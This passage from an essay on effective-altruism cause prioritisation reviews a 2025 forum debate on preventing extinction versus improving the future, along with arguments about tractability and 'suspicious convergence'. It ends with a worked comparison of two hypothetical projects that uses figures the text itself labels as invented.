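Such effects are likely for some of the improvements that Larks lists. One is a rule, meant to prevent wars, that settlers may claim whatever they reach by travelling directly away from Earth but may not cross into anyone else's sector. If a war between settlements could spread and destroy everyone, the rule would improve survival as well as quality, and an evaluator who counted only its effect on quality would undervalue it. The rule could also make extinction more likely if enforcing it required weapons powerful enough to destroy a settlement.

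### The debate of March 2025

For a week in March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate about whether it was better to reduce "the chance of our extinction" or increase "the value of futures where we survive". Readers could indicate on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that reducing extinction risk should come first. In *Discussion Thread*, the organiser, Toby Tremlett (2025), explained that the question was where the next talented person or funder would do the most good. He also counted better futures only if they came from something other than reducing extinction risk. These conditions avoid two of the errors, because they make the question about marginal effort and prevent the same benefit from being counted on both sides.

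The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, published the final vote as an image and gave no totals in its text. A total would have been hard to interpret even if it had been given, because voters disagreed about what they were voting on, and two people who wanted to fund the same AI project could have voted on opposite sides. The organisers, like Greaves, were concerned with all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI system that killed every human and built its own civilisation might not count as "our" extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore treated work on existential risk from AI as almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive. William Kiely ignored the organisers' definition because he thought it departed too far from the ordinary meaning, and he voted fairly strongly for preventing extinction.

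Voters also judged the options by different ends, so averaging their votes would not be meaningful. One cared only about reducing suffering, another thought the far future was likely to be bad on balance, and Michael St Jules relied on a person-affecting view.

#### Projects that do both

Peter Wildeford objected in the discussion thread that the two sides are less distinct than people think, because much ordinary policy work on global catastrophes deals with many threats besides extinction. Another participant said that few interventions predictably fall on one side. One reader explained the overlap by comparison with a serious car crash. Avoiding the crash is valuable both because it might kill you and because it might leave you much worse off if you survived. A war between great powers could likewise destroy humanity or leave it much worse off.

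Some participants went further and thought that mixed-purpose work has more leverage over the quality of the future than work aimed at quality alone. This may be true where one event, such as a war or a seizure of power, threatens both survival and quality. But having two kinds of benefit does not make a project better than one with a single larger benefit. For example, a peace campaign that adds 3 units of value through survival and 3 through quality is worse than a constitutional reform that adds 7 through quality alone.

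#### Which is easier to improve

David Manheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues that preventing extinction is much easier than improving the long-term future. We know most of the plausible causes of extinction and have at least some ways of dealing with them, if only by not causing them. Nobody has a similar list of what determines the quality of the future, which depends on complicated changes in technology and morality over centuries. He thinks that most attempts to improve it would help in some possible futures and do harm in others, and that we cannot tell how likely each is.

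In reply, Tyler John suggested that we could build AI agents with stable and well-understood goals. If they became the most powerful agents in the reachable universe, whoever chose their goals could predictably shape the future. Derek Shiller made the more general point that better technology may help us design institutions that preserve themselves. Manheim answered that giving powerful AI agents the right goals is AI alignment, which most people would consider closer to preventing existential risk. If he is right, someone who uses alignment to show that improving the quality of the future is tractable cannot also count it as a success for reducing existential risk.

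Some people say that the best ways to prevent extinction and to improve the future are the same, while others say that one task is much easier than the other. Both can be right, although Maxime Riché argued that they cannot. A treaty, for example, might greatly reduce the chance of a war that would kill everyone, only slightly improve the world that survives, and still be the best available project for both purposes.

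Nick Laing pointed to reformers who improved the future, including those who abolished slavery and won votes for women. They demanded specific changes in the laws and customs of their own time rather than trying to influence distant centuries. Their success is encouraging for someone like Ruth, who wants a particular bill passed. It is weaker evidence about the far future, because even the oldest of these reforms has lasted only a couple of centuries.

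In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill accepts that more people are willing to work on preventing extinction, which makes it more tractable but also less neglected. The US government values each life saved at about $10 million when it assesses regulations, and he infers from this that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. He doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he does expect spending to rise as the dangers become clearer. He sees almost no such willingness to pay for, say, putting the resources of other star systems to their best use.

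Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted the trillion-dollar figure because officials use the value of a life to make much smaller decisions. Tremlett noted that a government would spend far more than $10 million on a few hostages and often much less on cheap ways to save lives. Surveys by Coleman and colleagues, in which Americans ranked extinction behind healthcare and education, also suggest that the latent demand may not become actual demand.

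MacAskill thinks neglectedness should count for more than tractability here. He argues that tractability usually varies less between problems, and that where hardly anyone has tried, we cannot be confident that progress is very difficult. He recalls being sceptical about work on AI takeover ten years earlier, when there were only one or two places to do it, whereas now there are dozens of good organisations. This is a fair reason to fund some exploration, but it is weaker evidence that exploration will succeed, since people remember successful fields better than failed ones.

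### Suspicious convergence

People who already favour a reform may be tempted to say that it is also the best way to reduce existential risk. Gregory Lewis illustrates the general problem with a story about Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too. Lewis calls it surprising and suspicious when the same option is said to be best for two such different goals.

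What is best for one purpose is seldom best for another, even if the two usually go together. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the fastest runner is rarely the best thrower. Elite athletes have to specialise, and among the many people who are good but not exceptional runners, someone probably throws farther. Suppose a hundred projects are scored for justice and for safety, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The project with the highest justice score has only about a one-in-ten chance of also having the highest safety score, compared with one in a hundred if the scores were unrelated.

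The agreement is suspicious because a more likely explanation is that Oliver likes opera and has looked for reasons to keep supporting it. Lewis adds that this does not refute Oliver, since a biased person can be right. Eleanor should still listen to his arguments, but she should trust them less than if they came from somebody who had started by looking for the best way to improve welfare.

Ruth wanted the commissioner as a matter of justice before she thought about catastrophes. If she now says that the office would also reduce the risk a little, that isn't suspicious, because a reform can easily serve two purposes. She would need much stronger evidence to claim that it is the *best* way to reduce the risk. Daniel's support is less suspicious, provided he compared several options and chose the office because of what he found.

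One intervention may be better for both purposes simply because there are few options. If parliament has time for only two bills, one of them could easily be better for both. The purposes may also overlap, as they do for someone who wants both freedom and safety from existential catastrophe. Preventing a permanent tyranny is part of both ends, so a constitution that rules it out may well serve both.

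Lewis suggests checking whether a new belief changes anything else. If Ruth is really convinced that the office matters mainly because of existential risk, she should want to redesign it for that purpose. She might give up the commissioner's speeches for franker private briefings, or hire fewer planners and more virologists. If she concludes that the ideal office for reducing risk is exactly the one she already wanted, she probably hasn't looked very hard at the alternatives.

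The same test also applies to a researcher who has spent her career on preventing extinction, who may be too quick to conclude that her work is also the best way to improve the quality of the future. Lewis could not think of good examples of this error in far-future work, and said this might reflect his own bias. He also gave $1,000 to the Sentience Institute on condition that Anthis publish his comparison. Anthis, who had founded an organisation to do the work he was recommending, discussed how bias might affect people on both sides.

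### Comparing two projects

To compare the commissioner with laboratory alarms fairly, Daniel and Ruth have to agree on an end and measure both projects by it in the same unit. Suppose they choose the expected number of people alive today whom each project would save, and suppose either project could use the next $10 million. All the figures below are invented.

| Effect of the next $10 million | Commissioner | Laboratory alarms |
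|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of extinction | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Fewer deaths in ordinary disasters | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths from delays to vaccines | −500 | −200 |
| Total lives saved | 10,500 | 16,800 |

Each effect appears once, and each project gets credit for its side benefits and blame for its harms. The alarms save 6,300 more people.

The verdict could change if Daniel and Ruth chose another end. If they also counted 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the alarms would save an expected 200 million lives by lowering the chance of extinction, the commissioner would save 100 million, and deaths from ordinary disasters would hardly matter. But they would then have to count the quality of those future lives as well. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, if the commissioner's office made the surviving future better by two parts in a million, it would add the equivalent of 160 million lives,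 bringing the commissioner's total to 260 million and putting it ahead of the alarms. Nobody can measure so small an effect, so the choice under this end would depend on a guess. Daniel and Ruth should say so, and check whether any plausible guess would reverse the result.

The table leaves out the hearing that Ruth wants for future people because it isn't measured in lives saved. If she regards the hearing as one good among others, she can ask whether it is worth giving up 6,300 lives in expectation. That question is hard, but it is better to answer it openly than to inflate the estimate of how much the office reduces risk. If she thinks the living simply owe future people a hearing, she can't weigh it against lives saved. She should then tell Daniel that she will support only projects that provide a hearing, and compare those projects with each other.
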